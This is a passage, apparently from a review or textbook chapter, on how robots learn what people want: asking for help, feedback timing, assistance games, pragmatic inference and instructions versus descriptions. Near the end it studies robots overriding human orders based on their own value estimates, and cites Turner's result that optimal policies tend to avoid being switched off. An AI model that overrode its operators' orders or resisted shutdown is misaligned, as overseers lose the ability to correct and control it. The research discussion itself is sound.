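The robot could also have used its own sensors. A simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp from force measurements 99 per cent of the time, while no method exceeded 55 per cent from camera images. Asking a person also helps less if the robot misunderstands the answer. One model's accuracy after asking fell from 79 to 54 per cent when the answers described what had happened in ordinary words instead of using the wording in the robot's list of causes.

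One way to make confidence meaningful is to calibrate it on examples with known answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with a system called KnowNo. A language model lists a few possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability.

The program sets a probability cut-off for the options it will consider, using 400 example situations in which a person has labelled the right step. It looks up the probability that the model gave to each right step and chooses a cut-off that a set share of these probabilities meet or exceed, for example 85 per cent, with a small allowance for the limited sample. In a new situation, it keeps every option at or above the cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

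Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.65 and the metal bowl 0.3, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.05, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

This *conformal prediction* method guarantees that the right step will be among the remaining options at least 85 per cent of the time, even if the model's probabilities are poor. With a worse model, the robot asks more questions. In a kitchen task, it needed help in 67 per cent of cases with one language model and would have needed it in 86 per cent with another.

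Ren and colleagues also had a real arm sort toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75 per cent. It succeeded in 74 per cent of trials, compared with 38 per cent when it couldn't ask for help. It asked at 58 per cent of steps, while a simpler rule with the same planning success asked at 72 per cent. Even at the lower rate, a person may have to answer too often for the robot to be useful.

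The guarantee assumes that new situations resemble the 400 examples, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the step the person chooses. It counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or a spoon in the wrong drawer. Calibration can also make a robot overcautious. *Introspective Planning* (2024) found that its planner performed better without conformal prediction, but lost the guarantee.

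Newer versions relax some of these assumptions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) covers robots that may not be able to do what the person wants. The robot's program predicts the results of several possible movements and adds the option "none of the above". If several results could be what the person meant, the robot asks a question to clarify what they want. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot treats this as a gap in its skill and asks the person to take over and show it what to do.

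In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) have a robot ask for help when a predictor estimates that its next movement will be too far from an expert's. To set the threshold, they run complete practice tasks at each candidate value, keep the values whose failure rates pass a statistical test, and pick the one with the fewest requests for help. In simulation, the success rate was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher than that of a similar robot that never asked. Some improvement is to be expected, since an expert supplied the movement whenever the robot asked.

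### Feedback on request and feedback people volunteer

All these methods let the robot decide when it needs feedback, but people may judge that differently. Zhao (2026), in *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, found that robots' uncertainty only partly matches people's judgement of when they need to step in, so a robot with low uncertainty can still make the person next to it nervous.

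*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, October 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment on this, alongside a review of earlier work. Participants wearing headsets sorted objects by colour in a simulated workshop. A humanoid robot brought them crates and took the sorted ones to a conveyor belt, crossing the paths of two other robots. The humanoid stopped automatically if it came within a metre of anyone.

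While they worked, participants answered the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. One group could open the question whenever they liked by pressing a button. For the other group, it appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The session lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards participants filled in questionnaires about how safe and in control they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

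Forty-eight people took part, and Coroiu and colleagues excluded four who had given no feedback. That left 44, with 23 in the group that chose when to answer and 21 in the group that answered on request.

| | Answered on request | Chose when to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive answers | 93% | 78% |
| Match with how safe people felt | little or none | clear |

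The prompts produced more answers, and neither mental workload nor the time spent on each answer differed clearly between the groups, although the workload estimate is imprecise enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction. But volunteered feedback better reflected people's sense of safety. In the group that volunteered it, people who had felt less safe gave a smaller share of positive answers, while the prompted group showed hardly any connection. The estimated difference between the groups was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

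The volunteered answers may have carried at least as much information as the prompted ones, even though there were fewer of them. The prompted yes-or-no answers were positive 93 per cent of the time, so each carried at most 0.37 bits on average. The volunteered ones were positive 78 per cent of the time, so each carried at most 0.76 bits on average. By this rough calculation, five volunteered answers could convey slightly more than nine prompted ones.

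Coroiu and colleagues point out that both the timing and the wording of the prompts may have encouraged positive answers. The prompts appeared just as the robot had finished a delivery. As for the wording, the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was technically "sufficient" even when it felt too close. A prompt right after a near miss, asking whether the robot had made the person uncomfortable, might have worked much better. The experiment compares volunteered feedback with only one schedule of questions, which didn't depend on what had just happened, so it doesn't show that asking people is worse in general.

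Excluding the four people who gave no feedback could matter too. They presumably came mostly from the group that had to open the question themselves, and a real robot that relied on volunteers would learn nothing from people like them. Coroiu and colleagues also suggest that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to actual near misses, but the evidence is weak. The interval for that difference includes zero and, if a thumbs-up counts as 1, the estimates point slightly the other way.

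The participants worked at the researchers' institute, and the robot didn't learn from any of their answers, so it is still unclear which kind of feedback would train a better robot. For the inspection robot, using both seems sensible. The robot can ask when its choice of route depends on *w*, and the operator can object at any time to something the robot didn't ask about.

### Informative questions can make a robot look incompetent

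A robot learns the most from proposals that the operator is about as likely to refuse as to accept, but the operator may think it gets half of its plans wrong. Someone who urgently needs samples won't be impressed by an offer to give up three of them, even though it is the best question in the earlier table. The same problem arises for the robot scouts in Yuan, Gao and colleagues' computer game, because their questions to the commander are also proposals.

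The robot can look more competent by proposing its best guess at what the operator wants, but it then learns less. After two acceptances, the predicted chance that the operator will accept the thirty-minute proposal is 89 per cent, and the information gain falls from 0.82 bits to 0.31. This conflict is therefore worst at the beginning, when the robot has learned least and the operator is forming a first impression.

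*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a planner that rewards actions that should reveal the person's goal and actions that fit the goal the robot currently estimates is most likely. An engineer still has to decide how much weight each kind of action gets. The paper also warns that pursuing information gain can lead a robot to spend too long on situations that it is uncertain about but that are unlikely to reveal what the person wants.

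Language models seem to have the opposite tendency. Pathak and Krishna examined the questions from two of their models and found that most asked the person to confirm a cause the model already favoured. Neither model ever simply asked what had gone wrong. Asking for confirmation makes a robot sound as if it understands the situation, and it is sometimes the right choice. No other yes-or-no question can give the robot more information when the favoured cause has a probability of 0.5, but at 0.95 the answer provides at most 0.29 bits and the question mostly takes up the person's time.

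Explaining the question might ease the conflict. One participant in Bıyık and colleagues' 2020 study struggled to work out what the robot's comparisons were about and wanted the robot to explain them. The inspection robot could introduce its proposal with "I'm checking whether time matters more to you than samples." Refusing would then seem less like rejecting a plan. A refusal might also give the robot more information, because an operator who knows what the robot is trying to find out can choose an answer that helps it learn.

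## Reading feedback as deliberate teaching

People routinely choose their words for what a listener will infer. If an engineer says "some of the stairwells are safe", a listener will conclude that not all of them are, although the sentence would be literally true if they were. "All" would have been just as short and more useful, so an engineer who could have said it presumably would have. The philosopher Paul Grice called this kind of unspoken suggestion an *implicature*. The listener's conclusion is sound only if the engineer has checked every stairwell and wants to be helpful.

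A robot can reason about feedback in the same way. In *pragmatic inference*, it learns both from the feedback's literal meaning and from why the person chose that feedback over the alternatives. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023) reviews evidence that people do this from a very young age. Infants and toddlers can distinguish different ways of picking examples, and children can choose helpful evidence when showing someone how a toy works. The methods in the previous two sections mostly leave out pragmatic inference because they assume that people simply pick the option they like better.

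### A game with a shared reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe learning from a person as a game for two players on the same side. The person and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Researchers also call this an *assistance game*. The robot's aim is to get the person as much reward as possible, and it has to work out what that involves. (A robot that learns that its owner wants coffee in the morning should make some, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself.)

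The person gains whenever the robot understands them better, so giving up a little reward to show the robot something can be worthwhile even without an added bonus for teaching. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people do the task as well as they can, as if no robot were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that performing the task this way isn't always the best way to teach, even when the robot expects it.

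Their proof uses a person who likes paperclips and staples. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The reward is θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples, so θ plays the same role as *w*. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. The robot would then infer that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they like both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 in the first round but gains 4.1 in the second. Making one of each gives a higher total reward whenever θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

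Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated demonstrations on a grid with 500 different reward functions. In one example, an efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A demonstrator who was trying to teach also visited a second good area. Across the 500 reward functions, the robot estimated the reward more accurately and behaved better when the demonstrator was teaching.

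The best solution to such a game assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies beforehand, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, engineers can't program the person to follow a strategy.

### Learning from the replies a person didn't choose

Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, give a rule for learning from a teacher without any prior agreement. The teacher knows the right weights and repeatedly picks one example from a small batch. The learner assumes that the teacher tends to pick examples that bring its estimate closer to the truth. With a single weight *w*, that assumption amounts to

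probability of a reply = exp(−β × (estimate after that reply − *w*)²) ÷ sum of the same expression over all possible replies

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula again, but a reply now counts as better the closer it leaves the robot to the true *w*.

Suppose the inspection robot's estimate of *w* is 0.5 and the operator can choose between three replies. "More samples" would move the estimate to 0.4, "a little faster" would move it to 0.6, and "much faster" would move it to 0.7. With a β of 50, the formula gives these probabilities:

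| True *w* | "More samples" | "A little faster" | "Much faster" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

(A β of 50 sounds high next to the 2 in earlier examples, but squared distances between weights are small numbers.)

The operator picks "a little faster". A robot that takes this reply literally moves its estimate to 0.6 and learns nothing more. A pragmatic robot also considers that an operator with a *w* of 0.9 would almost certainly have picked "much faster". If it beforehand thought 0.6 and 0.9 were equally likely, it now gives 0.6 a probability of 0.88. An operator who always picked the most helpful reply would say "a little faster" only if *w* was between 0.5 and 0.65.

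This depends on the operator choosing that way. An operator who presses buttons at random picks each reply a third of the time whatever *w* is, so the reply contains no information about *w*, but the robot would still raise the probability to 0.88.

When there are many weights to learn, the learner in Yuan and colleagues' method first updates its estimate from the chosen example as usual. It then takes an extra step in the direction that makes the teacher's choice more probable relative to the examples the teacher passed over. Yuan and colleagues proved that this step can't slow the learner down if, among other conditions, the chosen example really is more helpful than the runner-up.

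They also tried the method with human teachers. Participants saw a map of 25 tiles coloured as good, bad or neutral, along with the learner's current guess. At each step they chose the most helpful of ten arrows, each showing which way to go from one tile. On all five maps, the learner that took account of the unchosen arrows got significantly closer to the true rewards than one that didn't. People didn't teach as well as a program that followed the rule exactly. When a program picked the arrows at random, the extra step brought no benefit, and Yuan and colleagues blame over-interpretation. (The robot scouts in a later section use a similar idea with human players.)

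### Cooking without naming the dish

In the rule above, the teacher assumes that the robot learns literally. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) instead model a person who chooses actions according to how the robot will interpret them, and a robot that interprets those actions on the assumption that the person chooses this way. Their program looks for a pair of strategies that fit each other.

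One test of this idea used a simulated kitchen where a person wants a particular meal but doesn't say which. In one example, the person wants soup, but the robot's best guess is salad. Both meals need tomatoes and bread, but only the salad needs spinach. At one point the person waits. Given the same actions by the person, a literal robot sticks with salad, while a pragmatic robot infers that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach by now, and so it helps to make soup.

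With four possible recipes, the pairs made the right meal this often:

| How reliably the person picks better actions | Person acts as if alone, robot reads literally | Person teaches, robot expects it |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always picks the best | 71% | 100% |

The improvement is large unless the person is very erratic. But the people were simulated, and they knew exactly what the robot believed. Both the person's behaviour and the robot's differ between the two columns, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the way the robot read the feedback.

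More than one pair of strategies may also fit. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who asks for a red or a blue object by pressing a red or a blue button. Pressing blue to get the red object would work just as well if both sides expected it. People usually settle on the obvious convention, but a program has to learn it or have it built in.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to compute exact solutions. Because the person knows what they want, the program can work out the person's best action for each robot plan instead of trying every strategy they might follow. On a similar kitchen task with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

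They also tested what happened when the simulated person didn't teach. When the person taught, the pairs made the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the person sometimes chose badly. When the person acted as though alone, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time if the person was perfectly rational and 40 per cent if not. A very preliminary pilot found some encouraging signs that real people do teach when they work with a robot.

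### When the person isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that assuming a person is teaching is riskier than assuming they aren't. In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a person who is teaching would always walk on the grass to show the robot that it may, while a person who isn't teaching would take the pavement half the time.

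Now the robot sees somebody take the pavement. If it started with even odds that grass is allowed, a literal robot lowers that probability to one third, while a pragmatic robot concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person wasn't teaching, the pragmatic robot has drawn a firm conclusion from a choice that may have been random.

Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds in every game where person and robot share a reward. The average results have this order:

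pragmatic robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with teacher ≥ literal robot with non-teacher ≥ pragmatic robot with non-teacher

The first and last steps hold because a robot does best when its model of the person is right. The middle step assumes only that a person who tries to teach a literal robot does no worse than one who doesn't try. So a robot that wrongly expects a teacher never does better than one that wrongly expects a non-teacher.

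They then tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved around a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some participants earned money only for their own score. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that the learner's score would add to their bonus. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who *were* trying to teach, which the theorem doesn't predict. (That second difference wasn't statistically significant.)

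Part of the reason is that people asked to teach don't always do it. Only 70 per cent of them fitted the teaching model better than the literal model. In a simulation with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. At 90 per cent, the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that nobody identified.

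The experiment with the arrows had the opposite result, perhaps because its teaching task was much simpler. Its participants could see the learner's current guess and chose from ten options that the learner also knew about. Milli and Dragan's participants had to make up a whole route for a learner they couldn't see. If that explains the difference, pragmatic inference should work better when people choose from a short list of replies than when they make up their own demonstrations.

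In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) reply to the objection by pointing out a danger in reading people literally. Suppose a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have stacked two blocks. The first shape needs a block beside the stack next, while the second needs one beside it and one on top, in either order. The person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of 0.25.

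Suppose the person wants the first shape and puts a block beside the stack. Everyone who wants the first shape would do this, but so would half of those who want the second, so a literal robot raises the probability of the first shape only to 0.4. It then puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have assigned the second shape an even higher probability. No move gets the person the shape they want, however rational the robot assumes they are.

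A pragmatic robot expects anyone who wants the second shape to put a block on top, because that shows clearly which shape they want. It therefore interprets a block at the side as a request for the first shape. Lazarski and Fisac proved that one round of this reasoning is enough to find a best strategy in games where both sides can work out which action stands for which goal. They argue that such a robot is easier to correct, whether or not its model of the person is accurate.

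The pragmatic robot will also respond to moves that nobody meant as signals. Suppose its starting probabilities are right, and three quarters of people want the second shape. If nobody is teaching, half of that group will put a block at the side, and the robot will build the wrong shape for 37.5 per cent of all users. The literal robot fails the 25 per cent who want the first shape, whether they teach or not. The pragmatic robot makes fewer mistakes if more than one person in three is teaching, and none if everybody is. Someone who has learned how it works can always get the right shape, which a quarter of the literal robot's users can't. That seems a good reason to prefer the pragmatic robot for people who will use it often.

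As a compromise, a robot could allow for both kinds of people. If the inspection robot assumes that half of all replies are random, "a little faster" multiplies the odds of 0.6 against 0.9 by 2.2 instead of 7.6. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and teaching models. It predicted people's behaviour much better, but the robot's inferences didn't improve. A model can score well by predicting common behaviour that already makes the reward obvious, but to infer the reward it has to be right about ambiguous behaviour. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead, which may mean keeping them simple.

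### How well a person and a robot can learn to cooperate

Even if the person is willing to teach, they and the assistant still need a way to arrive at matching strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms that provably do this over repeated rounds. In each round, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds, and then both receive the same reward.

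The guarantee compares their total reward with 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. Over T rounds, any total shortfall from that target grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If the two sides agree beforehand on a code the person can use to signal a change of strategy, the limit on the total shortfall improves to roughly the square root of T. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 then cuts the limit on the average shortfall by a factor of about 10, instead of about 3.

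Sixty-three per cent is a worst-case figure. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of famously hard problems. No one yet knows whether such algorithms exist.

The person's preferences may change from round to round, as an operator's might after an aftershock, but not in response to what the assistant does. The person also has to follow an algorithm that plans for both sides, which no operator will do by hand. And the assistant observes how much reward each round earned, whereas the inspection robot usually has to infer this from the operator. So for now, the result is mainly about what two cooperating programs can achieve.

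### Teaching a robot whose beliefs are hidden

A good teacher needs to know what the learner already believes. Fisac and colleagues gave their simulated people this knowledge. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues have the simulated person estimate the robot's beliefs from its actions. The program keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes, gives more weight to those that would explain the robot's latest action, and drops the unlikely ones.

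In a kitchen and a grid world, this method identified the person's preferences better than three earlier ones and earned the most reward in the larger kitchen tasks. With a β of 0.5, the person's actions were too random for the method to settle. The person's estimate of the robot's beliefs became accurate after about 260 steps with a β of 1, and after about 80 with a β of 10. However, the robot learned the person's preferences better with a β of 5 than with a β of 10. Li and colleagues infer that highly rational people may be worse at choosing actions that teach. Knowing what the robot believes doesn't help much if the person's actions look the same whatever they want.

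No real people took part, and an operator is unlikely to have the patience for 260 steps. The robot also still calculates as if the person's picture of its beliefs were correct.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) describes a method in which the person chooses which pairs of options to compare and the robot tells the person what it has learned. A robot that picks its own question can expect at most one bit of information from the answer, but a person who already knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which gives two bits. In simulation, a teacher who knew exactly what the robot believed needed about half as many rounds as a robot that chose its own questions.

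That advantage shrank when four teachers took turns, because none of them saw what the others had taught. An operator returning from a break might use several replies to teach the inspection robot to avoid cracked ceilings, unaware that a colleague has already done so. Mirenzi and Admoni therefore had the robot show the teacher a pair of options and indicate which one it currently rated higher. The robot picked either a pair that summarised its overall estimate or one that corrected the teacher's biggest misunderstanding.

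They tested both kinds of statement with 101 people, who took turns with a simulated ideal teacher. The robot's final estimate was closest to the truth when its statements targeted the misunderstanding. In the rounds that the participants taught, targeted statements helped more than no statements, but not more than the simple summary.

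## When the person cannot see enough to give instructions

An *instruction* specifies which action the robot should take, so whether it is a good one depends on where the robot is and what is in front of it. Even a patient, clear operator can't reliably give good instructions without seeing the robot's surroundings, and might send it up a collapsed stairwell. But they can still give a *description*, a message about what matters to them, because what they care about depends much less on the robot's situation.

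### A fork that isn't on the map

Suppose the inspection robot comes to a fork that the operator knows nothing about. Passage A takes 10 minutes and yields one sample, while passage B takes 25 minutes and yields three. Here it is easier to subtract the time taken from each score, still in units of ten minutes, than to add the time saved. This lowers both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

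score of A = (1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*

score of B = 3(1 − *w*) − 2.5*w* = 3 − 5.5*w*

B is better when *w* is below 0.57. If the operator said at the entrance that ten minutes are worth one sample, then *w* is 0.5 and the robot should take B, and the operator doesn't need to know about the fork.

The robot can use the same statement at later forks. Suppose the longer passage at the next fork offers three extra samples but takes forty extra minutes. At a *w* of 0.5, the samples add 1.5 and the time subtracts 2, so the robot should take the quicker way. The instruction "Take the longer passage", though good at the first fork, would have been a bad one here.

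The operator's statement doesn't have to be exact. If the robot knows only that *w* is between 0.5 and 0.6, it can't be sure that B is better, but B is at most 0.1 worse than the right choice. Leaving something out is more serious. Knowing that *w* is 0.5 doesn't help the robot decide what to do if B runs under a cracked ceiling. The robot also has to judge the passages correctly, because even a perfect *w* won't help if the robot expects three samples and finds none.

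### Four ways to lose sight of the robot

Sometimes a person can see only what a robot's cameras and sensors pick up. Engineers at the damaged Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had to work this way when they sent robots into areas with too much radiation for people. They could still give instructions, but a person can't direct a robot into a passage that its camera missed.

Delay makes it hard to instruct a rover on Mars. A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover that sends a question waits roughly 6 to 44 minutes for the answer, and a dust storm may have changed the view by then.

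Underwater vehicles exploring beneath Antarctic ice shelves can be cut off from their operators for hours because radio waves hardly travel through seawater. The operators have to give whatever guidance they can before the vehicle leaves.

A person can also be near the robot but unable to watch it. A nurse treating a patient can't watch a robot bringing supplies along the corridor, but may be able to answer a short question.

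These situations need different remedies. A better camera would help at Fukushima, but it wouldn't help the operators of a vehicle under the ice, who can't receive the pictures. The nurse needs fewer, better-timed questions. In all four situations, though, a message is more valuable if it stays useful when the situation changes.

### When to instruct and when to describe

*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) works out mathematically when each kind of message is better. In its example, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, which makes nine kinds. Green is worth 2 points, red 0 and blue −2. Spots add a point, stripes subtract one and a plain texture changes nothing. Each patch contains three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches.

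The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. An instruction names one kind of mushroom to pick, and if a patch doesn't have it, the tourist picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2". The *present utility* of a message is the reward the tourist can expect in the first patch after hearing it. The *future utility* is the average over all the patches they might visit. If the tourist will make H choices, then

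value of a message = (1 ÷ H) × present utility + (1 − 1 ÷ H) × future utility

H is the *horizon*. A horizon of 1 means close supervision, with a new message for every choice, while a long horizon means the tourist will mostly be alone.

An instruction can always name the best mushroom in the first patch, which earns the maximum possible average of 1.75 points. But the best instruction for later patches, "take the spotted green one", works in only a third of them. It earns 3 points in those and loses slightly on average in the rest, for an overall average of 0.75. The statement "Green is worth 2" averages about 1.3, because 64 of the 84 patches contain something green.

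Sumers and colleagues simulated guides for all 84 starting patches, with horizons from 1 to 10. Instructions earned more at short horizons and descriptions at longer ones. In one patch, a guide with a short horizon pointed the tourist to the spotted red mushroom. With a longer horizon, the guide warned against blue, and with an even longer one, it recommended green, although nothing in that patch was green. Instructions had only a small advantage in the first patch because, with three mushrooms to choose from, a description was often enough to identify the best one, but the advantage was larger when there were more options.

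The formula also applies to a guide who can't see the first patch. This guide's best estimate of the present utility is the average over all patches, which equals the future utility. The value of a message then doesn't depend on H, so the guide should give a description even if the tourist has only one choice to make. The operator outside the building faces the same problem at the fork.

### What people choose to tell a learner

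Sumers and colleagues then had real people act as guides. They recruited 119 participants online, and the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks each advised 28 tourists, producing 2,772 messages. Each tourist was visiting one, two or four patches, but the participant saw only the first. For each tourist, the participant chose one message from a list of nine instructions and sixteen descriptions.

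Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists who were visiting one patch and descriptions to the others. Three participants used only instructions, three used only descriptions and 93 used both. Nobody told them how the tourists did, so they apparently worked out for themselves that a description would be more useful later.

The researchers also compared several programs that learned from these messages. One took each message literally, while the others used pragmatic inference to estimate the values from the guide's choice of message. The pragmatic programs differed in their assumptions about how many patches the guide had in mind. Each program started with what it had learned from the message, then learned by trial and error over 25 choices.

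| How the program used the message | Average reward in later patches | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Took it literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumed the guide had one patch in mind | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumed the guide had four in mind | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knew the true number | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Inferred the number from the message | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Any message helped the program, and pragmatic inference helped further. The program didn't need to know the guide's horizon in advance, because it could estimate it from the type of message. An instruction suggests that the guide is thinking about the patch in front of them, while a description suggests that they are thinking further ahead.

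Pragmatic inference raised the average reward from an instruction by 0.42 points but lowered the average reward from a description by 0.07. The programs treated descriptions as likely exaggerations, such as a guide giving spots a value of 2 to make sure the tourist picked them, but people almost always told the truth. A robot would probably do better to take descriptions literally and treat instructions as clues to what the person wants.

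The participants had some advantages over a real operator. They had learned the exact value of every feature and could look it up at any time. The tourist also understood every feature the guide could mention, whereas a robot told to "stay where it's solid" may not be able to recognise solid ground.

### Whether to obey an instruction

If an instruction is a clue to someone's values, a robot might learn enough from earlier instructions to do better than it would by following the latest one. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that estimates the person's value weights from all the orders so far, then takes the action that scores best under those weights. Some software already works a little like the second robot, in that it can display a prediction of the path a remote user intended when network delays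 make their cursor jitter.

Suppose an operator with a *w* of 0.3 can see both passages at the fork. B is better by 0.95, but if the operator's β is 2, they will order A by mistake 13 per cent of the time, so an obedient robot loses about 0.12 per fork on average. A robot that has already learned *w* takes B every time and loses nothing.

Milli and colleagues proved that this holds generally in their model, where each choice is independent of the next. If the robot's model of the person is right, making the best use of past orders works at least as well on average as obeying, and works better unless the person always gives the best order. The more erratic the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by using its own estimate, but the longer it takes to reach that gain, because it learns less from each order.

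The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. If the operator orders A because B has a cracked ceiling, a robot that measures only time and samples may treat the order as a mistake and go into B. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, robots that lacked some of the relevant features disobeyed more often than they should have and could do worse than obedient ones. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary at first, but eventually did as well as robots with exactly the right features. This favours giving a robot too many features over too few, at least if it will receive enough orders to learn which ones matter.

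The researchers also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it finds the weights that make that order alone most probable and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the features are right, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

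The test would catch an operator who orders the robot through a passage that is slower and has fewer samples, because no *w* between 0 and 1 explains that choice. But it would miss the cracked ceiling over B, because a high *w* would also explain an order to take A.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their model assumes that the person can see what the robot sees and makes only random mistakes. An operator who has never heard of passage B is like the earlier one whose map left out the long corridor, so the robot can't infer *w* from their orders. Obeying doesn't fix the problem, because A may still be the worse passage. If the robot can get a message out, it should tell the operator about B. Otherwise it should rely on what the operator said about time and samples.

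The operator may also know things the robot doesn't. For example, an order not to go upstairs may be based on building plans that show a weak floor. Staying downstairs usually does little harm, so the robot should obey that kind of order even when it can't see a reason for it. Whether it should obey an order to go up a particular staircase depends much more on what is there now.

### Acting, waiting and keeping options open

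When no message arrives, the robot can act on its current estimate. Under a weighted sum, it only needs its average estimate of *w* to choose between the passages. After one accepted time-saving proposal in the earlier example, that average is 0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2, or 0.66, so the robot takes A. In Yuan and colleagues' game, the robot scouts can make proposals only once per round and then have to rely on their latest estimate. Without this limit, the commander could in effect steer them by refusing proposals until the right one came up. However, the latest estimate may be out of date, such as after an aftershock.

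Waiting is sensible if an answer is likely to arrive soon. Suppose a *w* of 0.8 and a *w* of 0.2 are equally likely. A robot that acts at once takes B, which scores 0.25 on average. If it knew which *w* was right, it would average 0.65. Each minute of waiting lowers the score by 0.05 on average, as before, so a clear answer is worth waiting up to eight minutes for. With the signal delays between Earth and Mars, the robot should wait when the planets are closest and act when they are far apart. A robot that is completely cut off gains nothing by waiting, and if the building is still shifting, standing still may not be safe.

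The robot can also avoid actions that it can't undo. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a method that rewards a robot for its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. These other goals can even be random. The idea is that a robot that can still do many things can probably still do the right thing once someone corrects it. The method produced cautious behaviour in simple simulated worlds. Turner also analyses a robot that learns its goal only after it has started work. Until then, it does best by choosing actions that score well on average across the goals the person might have.

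For the inspection robot, this could mean avoiding a drop it can't climb back up, even if the drop is the quickest way to the samples. But the robot's job is to cut samples out of walls, which is also irreversible. Someone has to set the penalty on change low enough to allow the changes the operator wants.

A robot could also go too far in keeping its options open. Turner proved that, in a range of reasonable situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids being switched off. So it matters that the penalty covers any change in the robot's abilities, including gains, and doesn't simply reward the robot for having more options.

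### What people have left behind

Even without messages, a robot may find evidence of what people want in the place where it works, such as the untrodden carpet from earlier. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. They imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its user, Alice, has told it where to go but forgotten to mention the vase. But she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact.

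The program considers the different things Alice might have done before the robot arrived. For each possible reward function, it calculates

probability of the room as it is now = sum of the probabilities of all the histories that end with the room in this state

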